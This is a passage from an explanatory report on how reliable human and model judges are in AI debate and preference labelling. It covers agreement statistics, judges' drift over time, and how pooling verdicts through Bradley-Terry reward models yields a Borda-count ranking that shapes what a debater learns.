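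The human average served mainly as a benchmark for model judges. When a model replaced one member of each pair, some models agreed with the remaining person as well as the original partner had, and the 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen-2.5 agreed better.

A model can agree with people more often than they agree with one another. Suppose each member of a panel gives the correct verdict 84% of the time and otherwise errs at random. Two members then agree with each other 73% of the time, while a model that always gives the correct verdict agrees with each of them 84% of the time. Even if there were no correct verdict, a model that voted with the majority could also agree with members more often than they agree with one another. Higher agreement with individuals can therefore mean that a model is close to the middle of the panel, so it doesn't establish that the model is right.

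Two judges can also rank speeches alike while using different parts of the scale. Strong model judges ranked the sources of speeches much as people did but gave lower scores, especially to machine-written speeches. Qwen-72B gave speeches from the old model GPT-2 an average of about 1.5, almost two points below the human average. Sternlicht and colleagues found that models whose scores had a similar spread to the human scores tended to have a higher kappa, even when they ranked the speeches less well.

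Differences in severity between judges don't matter if a judge only names a winner, because a harsh judge marks down both sides. They can matter when the reward depends on the gap between two scores, as in Anthropic's 2023 experiments. A judge who uses the whole scale then has more influence on the debater than one who gives everybody a 3 or a 4.

The organisers also screened labellers for this dataset, but they did it by mixing in control speeches designed to deserve low scores, which exposed anyone who was not paying attention. This removes careless labellers without penalising those who disagree with the majority about an ordinary speech. The scores are still an imperfect guide to verdicts on debates, because each labeller saw only one side's opening speech, with no reply.

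### Agreement among preference labellers

Preference labelling has produced far more data than debate, but much of it cannot show how often people disagree. *Whose Gold?* (2026), an analysis of disagreement between groups of labellers, gives several reasons. In PRISM, the dataset with the question about the South African president, each conversation has a single participant, so no two people judge the same item. HelpSteer2, a dataset from 2024, contains only combined scores and does not identify the labellers. MT-Bench, from 2023, has 3,355 human votes, but its authors and the experts they recruited overlapped on only 292 items.

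When researchers do collect several labels on the same pair, raw agreement is often well below 100%. *TaP* (2025), which describes an automatic method for generating preference data, tested agreement on a random sample of 300 prompts, each with two responses from different models. Human labellers agreed with one another nearly 80% of the time, above the 60% to 75% the paper gives for comparison.

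Agreement also depends on which responses the labellers compare, so a higher rate doesn't necessarily mean better labellers. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, two independent labellers agree 61% of the time when the quality gap between the responses is 1, 79% when it is 2, and 91% when it is 3. The same people could therefore produce any of these rates, depending on whether the responses come from two similar models or from a strong and a weak one. As training improves a debater, its arguments may become more alike in quality, and agreement could fall without any change in the judges.

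Model judges agreed with one another more than people did. In *TaP*, agreement among models was consistently above 90%, and the highest agreement between a model and the human labellers was 90.33%. *TaP* concludes that model labels reliably reflect human preferences. The agreement between models and people supports this for the paper's sample, but the agreement among models is weaker evidence, because models that all favour long answers will agree with one another even when the longer answer is wrong.

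Several papers from 2026 report on data with more than one label per item. *Whose Gold?* analyses MultiPref, a 2024 dataset in which two crowdworkers and two screened experts labelled each of 10,461 comparisons between responses. *SocialArena*, a benchmark of social intelligence in language models, collected preference labels from three people per sample. *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* had five people label each turn of a conversation. In *PairPref*, two labellers marked every reply they considered acceptable.

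| Source | Labellers compared | What they chose | How often they agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Whose Gold?*, on MultiPref | 2 experts | A point on a five-point preference scale | 49.9% |
| *SocialArena* | 3 | One of four labels | All three: 39%; only two: 53%; none: 8% |
| *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* | 5 | A label for each conversation turn | All five: about 25% |
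| *PairPref* | 2 | The full set of acceptable replies | Same set: 62% |

These numbers aren't directly comparable. Unanimity becomes rarer as a panel grows, even if its members are no less reliable. If judges each independently pick the better of two responses 84% of the time, two of them will agree on 73% of cases, three will be unanimous on 60%, and five on 42%. Exact agreement is also harder when there are more options. In *PairPref*, for example, labellers who disagreed about a single reply counted as choosing different sets.

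The three-person results from *SocialArena* imply that any two labellers agreed about 57% of the time, since all three pairs agree when the labels are unanimous and one pair agrees when only two labels match. The paper compares its results with labellers who guess evenly among the four labels, who would all agree only 6.25% of the time. On that assumption, two labellers would match by chance 25% of the time, and agreement corrected for chance would be about 0.42. But people rarely use every label equally often, so even labellers who guess can agree more often than this baseline predicts. If they used two labels 45% of the time each and the other two 5% each, chance agreement would be 41% and the corrected figure only about 0.27.

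The 49.9% agreement between experts in MultiPref presumably counts finer differences on the five-point scale as disagreements, such as a tie against a slight preference. The labels favour the response in position B by 1.78 to 1, so two people guessing between A and B at those rates would agree 54% of the time, and experts are unlikely to do worse than that. The disagreement still matters in practice because each comparison has only two experts, which leaves no majority when they differ. On about half the dataset, the supposed expert majority therefore depends on an arbitrary rule for breaking ties.

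*Whose Gold?* finds that disagreement between groups of labellers is large on individual items but, in the words of its subtitle, "hidden by small leaderboards". This can happen because a ranking averages over thousands of comparisons. If experts and crowdworkers disagree about many pairs, but neither group favours a particular model more than the other does, they will rank the models in the same order. A reward model trains on the individual comparisons, so a stable ranking is weak evidence that its training labels are reliable.

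### Random error or opposing camps

*Counting on Consensus* lists several possible causes of low agreement, including vague instructions, too little training and a subjective task. The agreement rate alone isn't enough to tell these causes apart. For example, two panels could both have an agreement rate of 73%, which is within the range that preference studies report, for different reasons.

On one panel, every judge holds the same standard but makes a random mistake in 16% of cases. Two of these judges are both right 70.6% of the time (0.84 × 0.84) and both wrong 2.6% of the time (0.16 × 0.16), so they agree in about 73% of cases.

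On the other panel, no judge ever makes a mistake. The judges belong to two camps with opposite standards, so the camps vote opposite ways in every debate. The larger camp contains 84% of the judges. Two judges picked at random agree if they belong to the same camp. Both come from the larger camp 70.6% of the time and both from the smaller camp 2.6% of the time, so they again agree about 73% of the time.

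Kappa is also the same for both panels, at about 0.46 if each side wins half the debates. On either panel, three judges picked at random would be unanimous 60% of the time, and five would be unanimous 42% of the time. But if the judges make random mistakes, a majority vote of many judges would recover the panel's shared standard, as Condorcet's jury theorem predicts. If they are split into camps, the vote would impose the larger camp's standard, and 16% of the judges would disagree with every result.

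Real camps would rarely disagree about everything. Two equal-sized camps that agree on most easy cases but disagree on 54% of all cases would also produce 73% agreement, as would many mixtures of camps and mistakes. Camps can also form over the meaning of a single word, such as "helpful".

Knowing which judge gave each verdict helps researchers narrow down why judges disagree. If all the disagreement comes from random mistakes that every judge makes at the same rate, every pair of judges agrees about 73% of the time, whereas if it comes from two fully opposed camps, some pairs always agree and others never do. To tell these explanations apart, researchers need judges who have ruled on many of the same cases, and they can't make the comparison with datasets that omit labellers' identities.

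Knowing which judge gave each verdict still isn't always enough to tell random mistakes from stable differences of opinion. Suppose each judge has a fixed opinion about each debate, but the opinions follow no common pattern, so a judge sides with one colleague on one debate and with another on the next. Every pair might then agree about 73% of the time, as they would if the judges were making random mistakes, even though each judge would give the same verdict if asked again.

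Evidence that people disagree more on hard cases is also ambiguous. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts*, a model judge giving yes-or-no ratings matched the human result 93% of the time when all five people agreed, and model judges did worse when people were divided. The paper treats human disagreement as a measure of an item's difficulty. The results are consistent with judges making more mistakes on harder items, but a model judge would also do worse on items that divide people into two camps, because it cannot match both.

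The difference matters when researchers decide whom to keep on a panel. Khan and colleagues removed the quarter of judges who agreed least with the consensus. In a group of 30, that rule would remove seven or eight people, enough to eliminate a camp of 16%, which would have about five members. The remaining judges would then agree perfectly. This does little harm for questions about a story, where agreement and accuracy ranked judges almost identically. But if the judges were choosing between information and sympathy, the same filter would discard one of the two standards, and researchers couldn't tell from the agreement rate afterwards that it had existed.

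Some evidence suggests that judges do differ in stable ways. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated how similar two AI responses were on a five-point scale. The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance as kappa does but can handle more than two labellers and missing ratings. Alpha was 0.61 for similarity of form but only 0.33 for similarity of meaning. Yet individual labellers were highly consistent when they saw some of the pairs again in reverse order. Random error alone cannot explain both results, because it would also make labellers disagree with themselves.

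These labellers judged similarity, not quality, so the result may not carry over to preferences or debates. Their differences were also often small. Ratings of meaning were within one point of each other 81.5% of the time, compared with 52% if labellers had picked uniformly at random on the five-point scale. Some labellers may have been stricter than others about what counts as similar. But the study's method of giving the same judge the same case twice can separate random error from stable disagreement.

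## How much one judge changes over time

Test-retest agreement is the share of repeated cases on which a judge gives the same verdict as before. It can fall below 100% because of within-judge inconsistency, in which verdicts vary without any trend, or drift, in which the judge's standard moves in one direction. A drifting judge might start the year voting for whichever debater exposes an error and end it voting for whichever gives more useful information.

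### Repeating cases after different gaps

A single retest can't separate random inconsistency from drift, but repeats after several different gaps can. Suppose a judge has a fixed standard and misapplies it at random 20% of the time. The judge repeats a verdict if both verdicts follow the standard (0.8 × 0.8 = 64%) or both depart from it (0.2 × 0.2 = 4%), so test-retest agreement is 68%. That rate is the same whether the gap is a day or a year.

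Now suppose the standard also moves, and by the time of the retest it favours the other debater in a share d of the cases. In those cases the judge repeats the old verdict only if exactly one of the two verdicts is a mistake, which happens 32% of the time (2 × 0.8 × 0.2). Overall,

agreement = 0.68 × (1 − d) + 0.32 × d = 0.68 − 0.36d

Suppose d, the share of verdicts reversed by a change in the judge's standard, is 5% after one month, 15% after three and 30% after six. Agreement with the judge's original verdicts is then 66%, 63% and 57%. This fall indicates drift, but random error makes it smaller. At six months, agreement is only 11 points lower than it would have been without drift, even though d is 30%.

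Researchers can also count how many verdicts changed in each direction. If a judge is only inconsistent, they should switch from the debater who exposed an error to the more informative one about as often as the reverse. If nearly all the switches go one way, the judge's standard has probably changed.

Memory could also explain falling agreement. A judge who remembers yesterday's verdict may repeat it, which raises agreement at short gaps. Agreement then falls as the memory fades, even if the judge's standard stays the same. Some judges also repeat themselves on purpose. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) describes a participant who twice marked an AI system's output as bad only to stay consistent with earlier grades. A judge like this would look steady in a retest even if their opinion had changed.

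### Preferences repeated after three days

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (October 2026), a study of AI memory, includes a small but direct retest of preference labels. Participants compared pairs of answers to queries from their own ChatGPT histories. Only one answer in each pair drew on stored personal details about the participant. The scale ran from "A much better" to "B much better", with "about the same" in the middle. Three days later, ten participants judged 75 of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices.

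| First choice | Same side three days later | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 | 58.6% |
| Much better | 34 of 46 | 73.9% |
| All | 51 of 75 | 68.0% |

With 75 repeats, the 95% confidence interval for the overall rate is about 57% to 79%. The uncertainty is probably larger than that, because all the repeats came from ten people, and one or two unusually changeable participants could have shifted the total. The 15-point gap between slight and strong preferences has a margin of error of about 22 points, so the sample is too small to establish that the gap is real. The gap is consistent with the Bradley-Terry formula, under which choices between responses of similar quality reverse more often.

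The judge with a constant 20% error rate would produce 68% agreement. Given the margin of error, any constant error rate from about 12% to 31% would fit the result. So would, for example, a 15% error rate combined with a change in the judge's standard that reversed 13% of the verdicts. That much drift in three days seems unlikely, but a study with only one gap between judgments can't rule it out. To detect a fall from 68% after three days to 60% after three months, researchers would need roughly 560 repeats at each gap.

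The 20% figure also depends on treating the repeat as a choice between two sides, but participants could also answer "about the same". Moving to that answer counted as a change, so some of the 24 changes may be weakened preferences rather than reversals. In the study's main data, 18% of judgements were ties. Someone who answered at random, with 18% ties, would return to their original side about 41% of the time, not the 50% expected from a two-way choice.

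Because the slight preferences were unstable, the researchers tested their reward model only on pairs in which someone had rated one option "much better". Participants still changed about one in four of these choices. If random error explains the changes, participants err on about 15% of labels, and a model that perfectly predicted their underlying preferences would still match only about 85% of the labels. The study's model matched 72.8%.

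### Similar prompts with different scores

Larger datasets contain few exact repeats, so Ghafouri and colleagues looked for similar prompts that the same person had scored. They used PRISM, in which people rate AI responses, and PluriHarms, in which people rate how harmful a prompt is on a scale from 0 to 100. They counted a pair as inconsistent if the two scores were at least 15 points apart.

| Dataset | Inconsistent pairs | Median labeller's own rate |
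|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 136 of 683 (19.9%) | 56.4% |
| PluriHarms | 240 of 673 (35.7%) | 36.7% |

The PRISM figure is hard to interpret. In a robustness check with the same similarity threshold, Ghafouri and colleagues counted 24,138 inconsistent pairs out of 43,933, or 54.9%. The two counts evidently cover different sets of pairs, and neither is a reliable estimate of how often people contradict themselves.

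Similar prompts can also have very different responses. Of the 136 inconsistent pairs, 135 had identical prompts but only 65 had identical responses. In the rest, the labeller scored two different responses, and one may have been better. In 44 pairs, the prompt, response and AI model were all the same, and the scores differed by 35 points on average. These exact repeats include the greeting that one person scored at 10, 50 and 100. But the researchers selected the repeats because their scores differed, so the repeats show how far apart two scores can be but not how often scores differ.

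In PluriHarms, nobody rated the same prompt twice. The 673 comparisons come from only seven pairs of prompts, and in four of those pairs the scores should differ. In one pair, for example, one prompt asks how a school records grades and the other asks what personal details the school keeps about its pupils. Ghafouri and colleagues expected the broader request to get a higher harm score, so a labeller who sensibly rated it 20 points higher still added to the 35.7%.

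The other three pairs differ only in wording, which makes them a better test. Labellers' scores were within 15 points of each other in 70.8% of these comparisons and more than 30 points apart in 16.7%.

In one of these pairs, two questions about finding weaknesses in an app averaged 48.2 and 49.3, although 22% of labellers scored them more than 30 points apart. Some labellers must have scored the first question higher and others the second. In another pair, two requests about overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls averaged 79.6 and 64.7, so the change of wording shifted the panel's scores as a whole. Averaging over labellers would remove most of the scatter on the app questions, but not the 15-point shift on the reactor requests.

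These figures measure sensitivity to wording, along with some real differences between prompts. They don't measure change over time, since the analysis doesn't compare shorter gaps with longer ones. A labeller whose standard never changed could still react to the phrase "ignoring alarms".

Most PluriHarms labellers were nevertheless more consistent than chance. Ghafouri and colleagues took each labeller's scores within a theme, such as privacy, and divided their variance by the variance of random sets of the same person's scores. A ratio of 1 would mean that scores within a theme varied as much as scores for prompts picked at random. Most labellers averaged below 1, so their scores depended at least partly on the theme. This is weak evidence of consistency, because a labeller can waver a good deal and still give privacy prompts lower scores than prompts about violence. Even a perfectly consistent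 labeller would not reach 0, since prompts within a theme differ in how harmful they are.

The steadier half of the labellers gave harm ratings that were 13 points higher on average. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency is biased towards leniency. But severity could also produce some of the apparent steadiness, because labellers who rate nearly every prompt on a dangerous theme close to 100 have little room to vary.

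### Retests over weeks and months

Most evidence about longer gaps comes from labelling tasks other than judging preferences. In *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (Markiewicz, Bajcar and colleagues, 2026), 25 people identified techniques of social influence, such as flattery, in AI-written dialogues. Each person labelled 30 texts in one week, about 175 others over the next two weeks, and then the original 30 again from scratch.

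When people labeled a second time, they kept an average of 65% of their labels for each technique. Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance, was 0.44 between a person's first and second labels and 0.32 to 0.33 between different people. If stable differences of opinion had caused all the disagreement, as in the two-camps example, self-agreement would have been close to 1. It was only a little higher than agreement between people, so much of the apparent disagreement between people was probably change within each person.

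Some of that change was systematic. Labellers used a broad category called "liking" 25% less often and a more specific one called "labeling" 46% more often, and the most common substitution was from "liking" to "labeling". Markiewicz and colleagues believe that people had learned to tell overlapping techniques apart. The total number of labels barely changed, from 1,821 to 1,816, so comparing totals alone would not have revealed the shift.

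A judge's labels can also drift without a retest revealing much. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) had two people judge whether particular uses of antithesis in research papers were annoying. Each person's items included 80 hidden repeats, of which one person labelled 61 the same way and the other 67. The second person's changes gave little sign of drift, since only two items became annoying and none stopped being annoying. Yet that person's rate of "annoying" labels for papers from 2026 rose from 5.6% to 10.0% between two batches labelled on different days. The items came in random order, so a difference in the papers probably doesn't explain the rise.

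The two results are compatible, because a rise of 4.4 points would change only three or four of 80 labels, even if every repeated case was read once in each batch. Tracking the rate across randomly ordered cases can reveal a small shift that a short retest misses. In this study, the rate was flat within each batch, so the standard seems to have jumped between sessions instead of moving steadily. When a standard drifts this way, agreement between two verdicts depends on whether a jump falls between them, and a longer gap matters only because it is more likely to include a jump.

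One judge can be almost perfectly consistent on a rule-bound task. *Correction as Annotation* (2026) describes a single expert marking the grammar of medieval Latin documents, in which the same formulas recur. When near-identical passages came up weeks or months apart, the expert's decisions matched at least 99% of the time. The paper calls this an upper bound, because formulaic passages are the easiest to treat consistently.

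| Source | What people judged | Gap | Kept on repeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* | The better of two responses | Three days | 68% |
| *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* | Uses of antithesis | Varied | 76% and 84% |
| Markiewicz and colleagues | Influence techniques | About two to four weeks | 65% |
| *Correction as Annotation* | Latin grammar | Weeks or months | 99% to 100% |

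In these rows, the task with some of the longest gaps has the highest agreement, so the kind of judgement evidently matters more than the gap. The rows therefore don't show how agreement changes with time. To find drift, researchers have to vary the gap within one task. Markiewicz and colleagues cite Abercrombie and colleagues (2023), who found that self-agreement on hate-speech labels fell over time. A debate judge, who weighs arguments without a rulebook, is closer to the people labelling hate speech than to the Latin expert.

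A judge's measured consistency also depends on how researchers count a match. Shvets (2026), in *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, studied one expert who divided three Sumerian myths into segments and labelled what each segment did in the story. In readings months apart, the expert divided the texts in much the same places but labelled the segments differently. The sequence of labels was largely the same but shifted by one step, so counting only exact matches would understate how much of the interpretation stayed the same. With one reader and three texts, the result is only an illustration, but a debate judge could similarly notice the same decisive exchange both times and weigh it differently.

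### Why a judge's standard moves

One reason a judge's grades change over time is that people work out their criteria while judging. Shankar and colleagues gave nine software practitioners a tool for grading AI outputs. Most of the outputs were lists of the people and organisations named in tweets. Participants needed criteria to grade the outputs, but they discovered many of them while grading. Shankar and colleagues call this *criteria drift*.

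Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria after seeing a new kind of bad output, and five reinterpreted a criterion they already had. Two participants, for instance, first rejected any output with an entry that wasn't a proper noun. After seeing how often such entries appeared, they wanted to require only that *most* entries be proper nouns. Several participants went back to change earlier grades. One said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it," when unsure whether names taken from hashtags should count.

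The sessions lasted about an hour, so a person's standard can change within one sitting. The study is qualitative and doesn't measure how many grades would have changed on a retest. Its participants were also designing their own criteria, whereas a debate judge receives an instruction. But an instruction such as "the most useful true thing" still leaves the judge to fill in many criteria.

Practice and feedback can also change a judge's standard, sometimes for the better. For example, judges who learn the official answer after each debate can adjust whatever misled them. Markiewicz and colleagues gave no such feedback, but their labellers still became faster and more certain. By the end, the experts among them also agreed slightly more with one another, while the other labellers did not.

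It is less clear whether the later labels were better. Markiewicz and colleagues trained AI models on each set of labels and tested them on the texts from the middle of the project. The later labels gave slightly better results, with one model's score rising from 0.521 to 0.536 when trained on 30 examples. But the same people had labelled the test texts after the first round, when their standard may already have moved towards the one they used for the later labels. The higher scores could therefore reflect this shared standard rather than better labels.

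Fatigue is a plausible cause, but the evidence for it is indirect. The labellers' average score on a workload questionnaire rose from 50.8 after the first round to 60.6 after the last, with higher ratings for effort and frustration. Fatigue might lead people to do less, and the time spent on each text did fall from 6.6 minutes to 5.9, but the experts listed more consequences of the persuasion per text, 3.3 instead of 2.3. Markiewicz and colleagues attribute the higher workload scores to learning, which makes people more aware of their mistakes. Both explanations could be partly right, since labellers can get tired during an afternoon's work while still learning over the month.

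Changed instructions should produce a jump on a known date, which makes their effect easier to detect than a gradual shift. The effect is hard to isolate if other things change at the same time. Markiewicz and colleagues held a session to answer questions after the first 30 texts. They avoided using any text as an example, but comparing the first and last labels still mixes the effect of the session with the effect of practice.

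Debate training adds another cause of change because the debaters improve. If judges form their criteria in response to what they see, better debaters give them new things to respond to. Early on, a judge may take a debater's concession of a small point as a sign of honesty. After fifty debates in which both sides make such concessions, the judge may give them no weight. This extends Shankar and colleagues' finding by analogy, and a direct test would require judges to judge old transcripts again after seeing stronger debaters. Without such a test, a change in verdicts could come from the judges, the debaters or both.

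A panel's standard can drift when someone joins, even if no individual judge changes. *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* (2026) reports a labelling round in which a new judge joined two returning ones. The new judge found stigma in 66.7% of items, compared with 30.0% and 24.7% for the other two. If each judge supplies an equal share of the labels, adding the new one raises the panel's rate from about 27% to 40%. In pooled labels without names, this would look like a sudden change of standard, although retesting each judge would show no change.

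### What debate studies could measure

Debate studies with human judges have produced thousands of verdicts but little evidence about how much one judge changes over time. Khan and colleagues ran their human experiments from November 2023 to January 2024, long enough for a judge's standard to change. They used new questions for each experiment because, as they note, a judge can't be given the same question more than once.

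Testing a judge's consistency by repeating a case is harder with debates than with most labelling. A judge who has read a debate about why the doctor left town knows the main quotes and the arguments on both sides, and may have learned the answer. On a second reading, the judge could change the verdict because of that knowledge or repeat the first verdict from memory. In either case, the second verdict wouldn't show what the judge would have decided on seeing the case afresh.

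Verdicts on different questions are also weak evidence of how much a judge changes. Across Khan and colleagues' experiments, judges were 86% to 92% accurate in debates between the stronger AI models where the judge asked no questions. These similar scores don't establish that the judges were stable, because the questions, prompts and debater models changed as well. A judge can also change standard without becoming more or less accurate, for example by relying less on quotes and more on whether a debater answered the opponent.

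Researchers could avoid giving a judge the same debate twice by preparing two sets of debates, matched as closely as possible in difficulty, length and type of evidence. The same fixed version of the debater would argue in both sets. Half the judges would get set A in January and set B in June, and the other half would get them in the opposite order, so that any difference in difficulty between the sets would cancel out.

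This design could measure drift in a judge's general tendencies. Suppose a judge sees 100 debates in January and another 100 in June, and in each debate one debater exposes an error while the other gives more useful information. If the judge votes for the debater who exposes the error 60 times in January and 75 times in June, the difference is 15 points with a margin of error of about 13, which is just enough to suggest that the judge's standard has moved. The estimate would be more precise for a whole panel. Researchers could also bring in new judges in June to check whether the shift comes from experience of judging or from something else that changed in between.

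Matched questions couldn't measure how inconsistent a judge is on a particular case. If a judge votes for caution in one debate and for boldness in its match, the judge may have wavered, or the debates may differ in some way the researchers failed to match. Measuring inconsistency on a particular case still requires exact repeats, which would work best on questions with no answer to learn, such as the one about the manager. Even then, the first debate may have changed the judge's mind for good reasons.

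Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each labeller's items, with at least 20 other items in between, and say that 15 to 20 repeats are enough to estimate one person's consistency reliably. That number seems too low for verdicts with two options. If a judge gives the same verdict on 68% of 20 repeats, the margin of error is about 20 points either way, so the judge could be close to guessing or could rarely waver. Twenty repeats could expose someone who votes at random on easy cases, but researchers would need about 84 to estimate an ordinary judge's consistency to within 10 points.

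## What a debater learns from pooled verdicts

Pooling verdicts does little harm when the judges' departures from the intended standard cancel out, but they do so only under strict conditions.

### When errors cancel

Suppose every judge holds the intended standard but gives the wrong verdict at random in 20% of debates. A style of argument that deserves to win a share p of its debates will then win 0.8p + 0.2(1 − p), or

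0.2 + 0.6p

A style that deserves to win 70% of the time wins 62%, and one that deserves to win 50% still wins 50%. The better style stays ahead, but its lead shrinks from 20 percentage points to 12, so detecting that lead takes about 2.8 times as many debates. Any error rate below 50% slows training in this way without changing what the debater eventually learns.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove a similar result for reward models. In their model, an option's value in a given judgment is its average value over all judges and dates plus a random error from hidden context. If the errors are independent and follow the same distribution for every option, then under mild conditions a Bradley-Terry reward model with enough data ranks the options by their average value. This ranking matches the intended standard if the averages do.

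Even random errors can violate the condition that errors be alike for every option. Suppose a technical style deserves to win 80% of its debates, but judges find it hard to follow and err at random 40% of the time. A simpler style deserves to win only 60%, and judges err at random on it 5% of the time. The technical style then wins 56% of its debates and the simpler one 59%, so the debater learns the simpler style even though every judge holds the intended standard.

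Judges can also make the same errors. If 100 people judge one debate and their errors have a correlation of 0.1, their average verdict is only about as reliable as that of nine independent judges. Over many debates, shared errors still cancel out if they are random, but not if the same feature causes them each time. If judges tend to overlook missing evidence when a debater sounds confident, more debates will only teach the debater more firmly that sounding confident wins.

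### The Borda count theorem

The harder case is a panel whose members apply different standards. Siththaranjan and colleagues treat the judge's identity as hidden context and prove that a Bradley-Terry reward model fitted to pooled comparisons ranks options by their *Borda count*. The name comes from Jean-Charles de Borda, who championed the corresponding voting rule in the 18th century. An option's Borda count is the average probability that it beats another option:

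Borda(a) = average of P(a beats b) over all other options b

Here P(a beats b) is the share of all verdicts on that pair, from the whole panel, that favour a. The theorem rests on these assumptions:

- The reward model has unlimited data.
- Every pair of options is equally likely to come up, and the judge for each comparison is a random member of the panel.
- The reward model can give each option any score, whatever scores it gives the others.

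Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, a survey of what voting theory implies for AI training, give a short proof. At the best-fitting scores, a slight change to option a's score brings no improvement. Calculus turns this into a condition on win rates: the model's predicted win rate for a, averaged over its opponents, must equal the actual one. If σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)) is the Bradley-Terry probability that an option wins when its score is higher by x, then

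average of σ(u(a) − u(c)) over all options c = Borda(a)

For convenience, both sides of the condition count a comparison of a with itself as a tie, which doesn't affect the order of the options. Let f(t) be the average of σ(t − u(c)) over all options c. By the condition, Borda(a) = f(u(a)) and Borda(b) = f(u(b)). Since f(t) rises with t, option a has a higher score than b exactly when it has a higher Borda count.

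Halpern and colleagues trace the condition on win rates to Ernst Zermelo's 1929 work on scoring tournaments. The condition guarantees that the reward model gets each option's overall win rate right, but it can still be wrong about individual pairs.

In the earlier case of advice about a manager, suppose 60% of judges rank the explanation (a) first, the draft email (b) second and sympathy (c) third, while the other 40% rank them b, c, a.

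| Response | Against explanation | Against email | Against sympathy | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation (a) | – | 60% | 60% | 0.6 |
| Draft email (b) | 40% | – | 100% | 0.7 |
| Sympathy (c) | 40% | 0% | – | 0.2 |

The email gets the highest score, although most judges put the explanation first. With unlimited data, the fitted scores are about 1.55 for the email, 1.24 for the explanation and 0 for sympathy. The reward model therefore predicts that the explanation beats the email 42% of the time and beats sympathy 78% of the time, when the true figure is 60% for both. The two errors cancel in the explanation's average win rate, and the fit only has to match that average.

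### Which options the judges compared

If the designers remove sympathy from the comparison, the explanation beats the email 60% to 40% and gets the higher score. No judge has changed their mind, and no judge ranked sympathy first. Sympathy affected the result only because the email beat it more often than the explanation did.

The scores also depend on how often each response appears. Halpern and colleagues state the theorem for the case where a model generates the responses and some are more common than others. Each comparison then counts in proportion to how often the opposing response appears. In this example, the email scores higher than the explanation when sympathy makes up more than 20% of the responses, and lower when sympathy makes up less.

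That share can depend on which answers happen to be sampled. A language model may produce many paraphrases of one answer, and each paraphrase adds to that answer's weight in the comparison. People can also exploit this effect deliberately. *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) finds that when AI models are ranked by Borda count from people's preferences, strategically choosing which models to enter can raise a model's rank.

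Training changes the mix of responses. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out that the best-fitting reward model depends on which model generated the responses, so designers have to refit it as training changes the model. Suppose sympathy makes up a third of responses at first. The first reward model favours the email, and training makes sympathy rare. A second reward model, fitted to the same judges' comparisons of the new responses, then favours the explanation.

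Judges who understand the rule can also manipulate it. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that the Borda count can give voters a reason to misreport their preferences. If the 60% who favour the explanation falsely vote for sympathy over the email, the email's Borda count drops from 0.7 to 0.4, and the explanation wins with 0.6.

Pooling the votes differently gives a different winner. According to Halpern and colleagues, many developers first reduce the votes on each pair to a majority verdict and train only on that. The reward model then ranks responses by how many others they beat, which is called the Copeland rule. The explanation beats both alternatives by 60% to 40%, so it would come first. Majority voting therefore changes the standard for ranking responses, even if designers regard it as only a way to clean noisy data.

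In the study of Malaysian participants described earlier, the apparent favourite also depended on how verdicts were counted. Chua and colleagues labelled the three responses to each prompt A, B and C. When they picked a single winner per prompt, A won 57 times and B only 36, although participants had accepted B slightly more often in total (220 times against 212). With three participants per prompt, ties must have been common, and the way the researchers broke them may explain part of A's lead.

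### From the theorem to real reward models

Real reward models compute all scores from shared parameters rather than keeping a separate score for every response, so a change that fits one comparison better may fit another worse. Halpern and colleagues describe a theorem by Ge and colleagues about reward models that add up weighted features of a response. Such a model can rank one response below another even when every labeller prefers the first, which the Borda count would never do. The reversal happens when the two responses differ mainly in a feature that matters little for fitting the other comparisons. The proof constructs a case where this occurs, so it doesn't show how common such cases are.

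Reinforcement learning can then magnify a small difference in score. Suppose the untrained assistant gives the explanation and the email equally often. The standard method penalises moving away from the starting model, and training ideally multiplies each response's original probability by exp(β × score), where β is larger when the penalty is weaker. The email's lead of about 0.3 makes it 1.4 times as likely as the explanation when β is 1, and about 21 times as likely when β is 10. At the higher value, the assistant almost always chooses the email over the explanation, even though judges preferred the explanation 60–40.

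Siththaranjan and colleagues also tested what pooling does in practice. They used a public Anthropic dataset in which some labellers had chosen the more helpful response and others the less harmful one. In the original data, the prompt often revealed which question the labeller was answering, so the researchers had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the comparisons using the opposite question. They then trained reward models on each set of labels and on both combined. They tested the models on 187 pairs of responses, one safe and one harmful, to prompts designed to trick an assistant into giving harmful help.

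| Training labels | Harmful response scored higher | Agreement with helpfulness labels |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both, pooled | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The pooled model scored the harmful response higher in about a quarter of pairs, close to the midpoint of the other two models' rates and a standard that neither set of instructions had set. These were small models from 2023, and a model supplied many of the labels, so the exact percentages mean little today. But the experiment confirms that a reward model can learn a compromise between two instructions when its data doesn't distinguish them.

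### A debater rewarded directly by the judges

A debater can also learn from pooled verdicts without a reward model. Suppose each debate goes to a random judge, and the debater doesn't know who it is. The panel has three types of judge, and the debater can adopt one of three styles. The designers want careful argument. Against a fixed set of opponents, the styles win at these rates:

| Style | Type X (40% of judges) | Type Y (35%) | Type Z (25%) | Whole panel |
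|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful argument | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.5975 |
| Confident argument | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Heavy quotation | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.625 |

The last column averages the win rates, weighting each judge type by its share of the panel. For careful argument, this gives 0.40 × 0.70 + 0.35 × 0.55 + 0.25 × 0.50 = 0.5975. Heavy quotation has the highest average, so the debater learns it, although it is the favourite style of only a quarter of the judges. Switching between styles would help only if the debater could identify the judge, because otherwise its win rate would just be an average of the styles' win rates.

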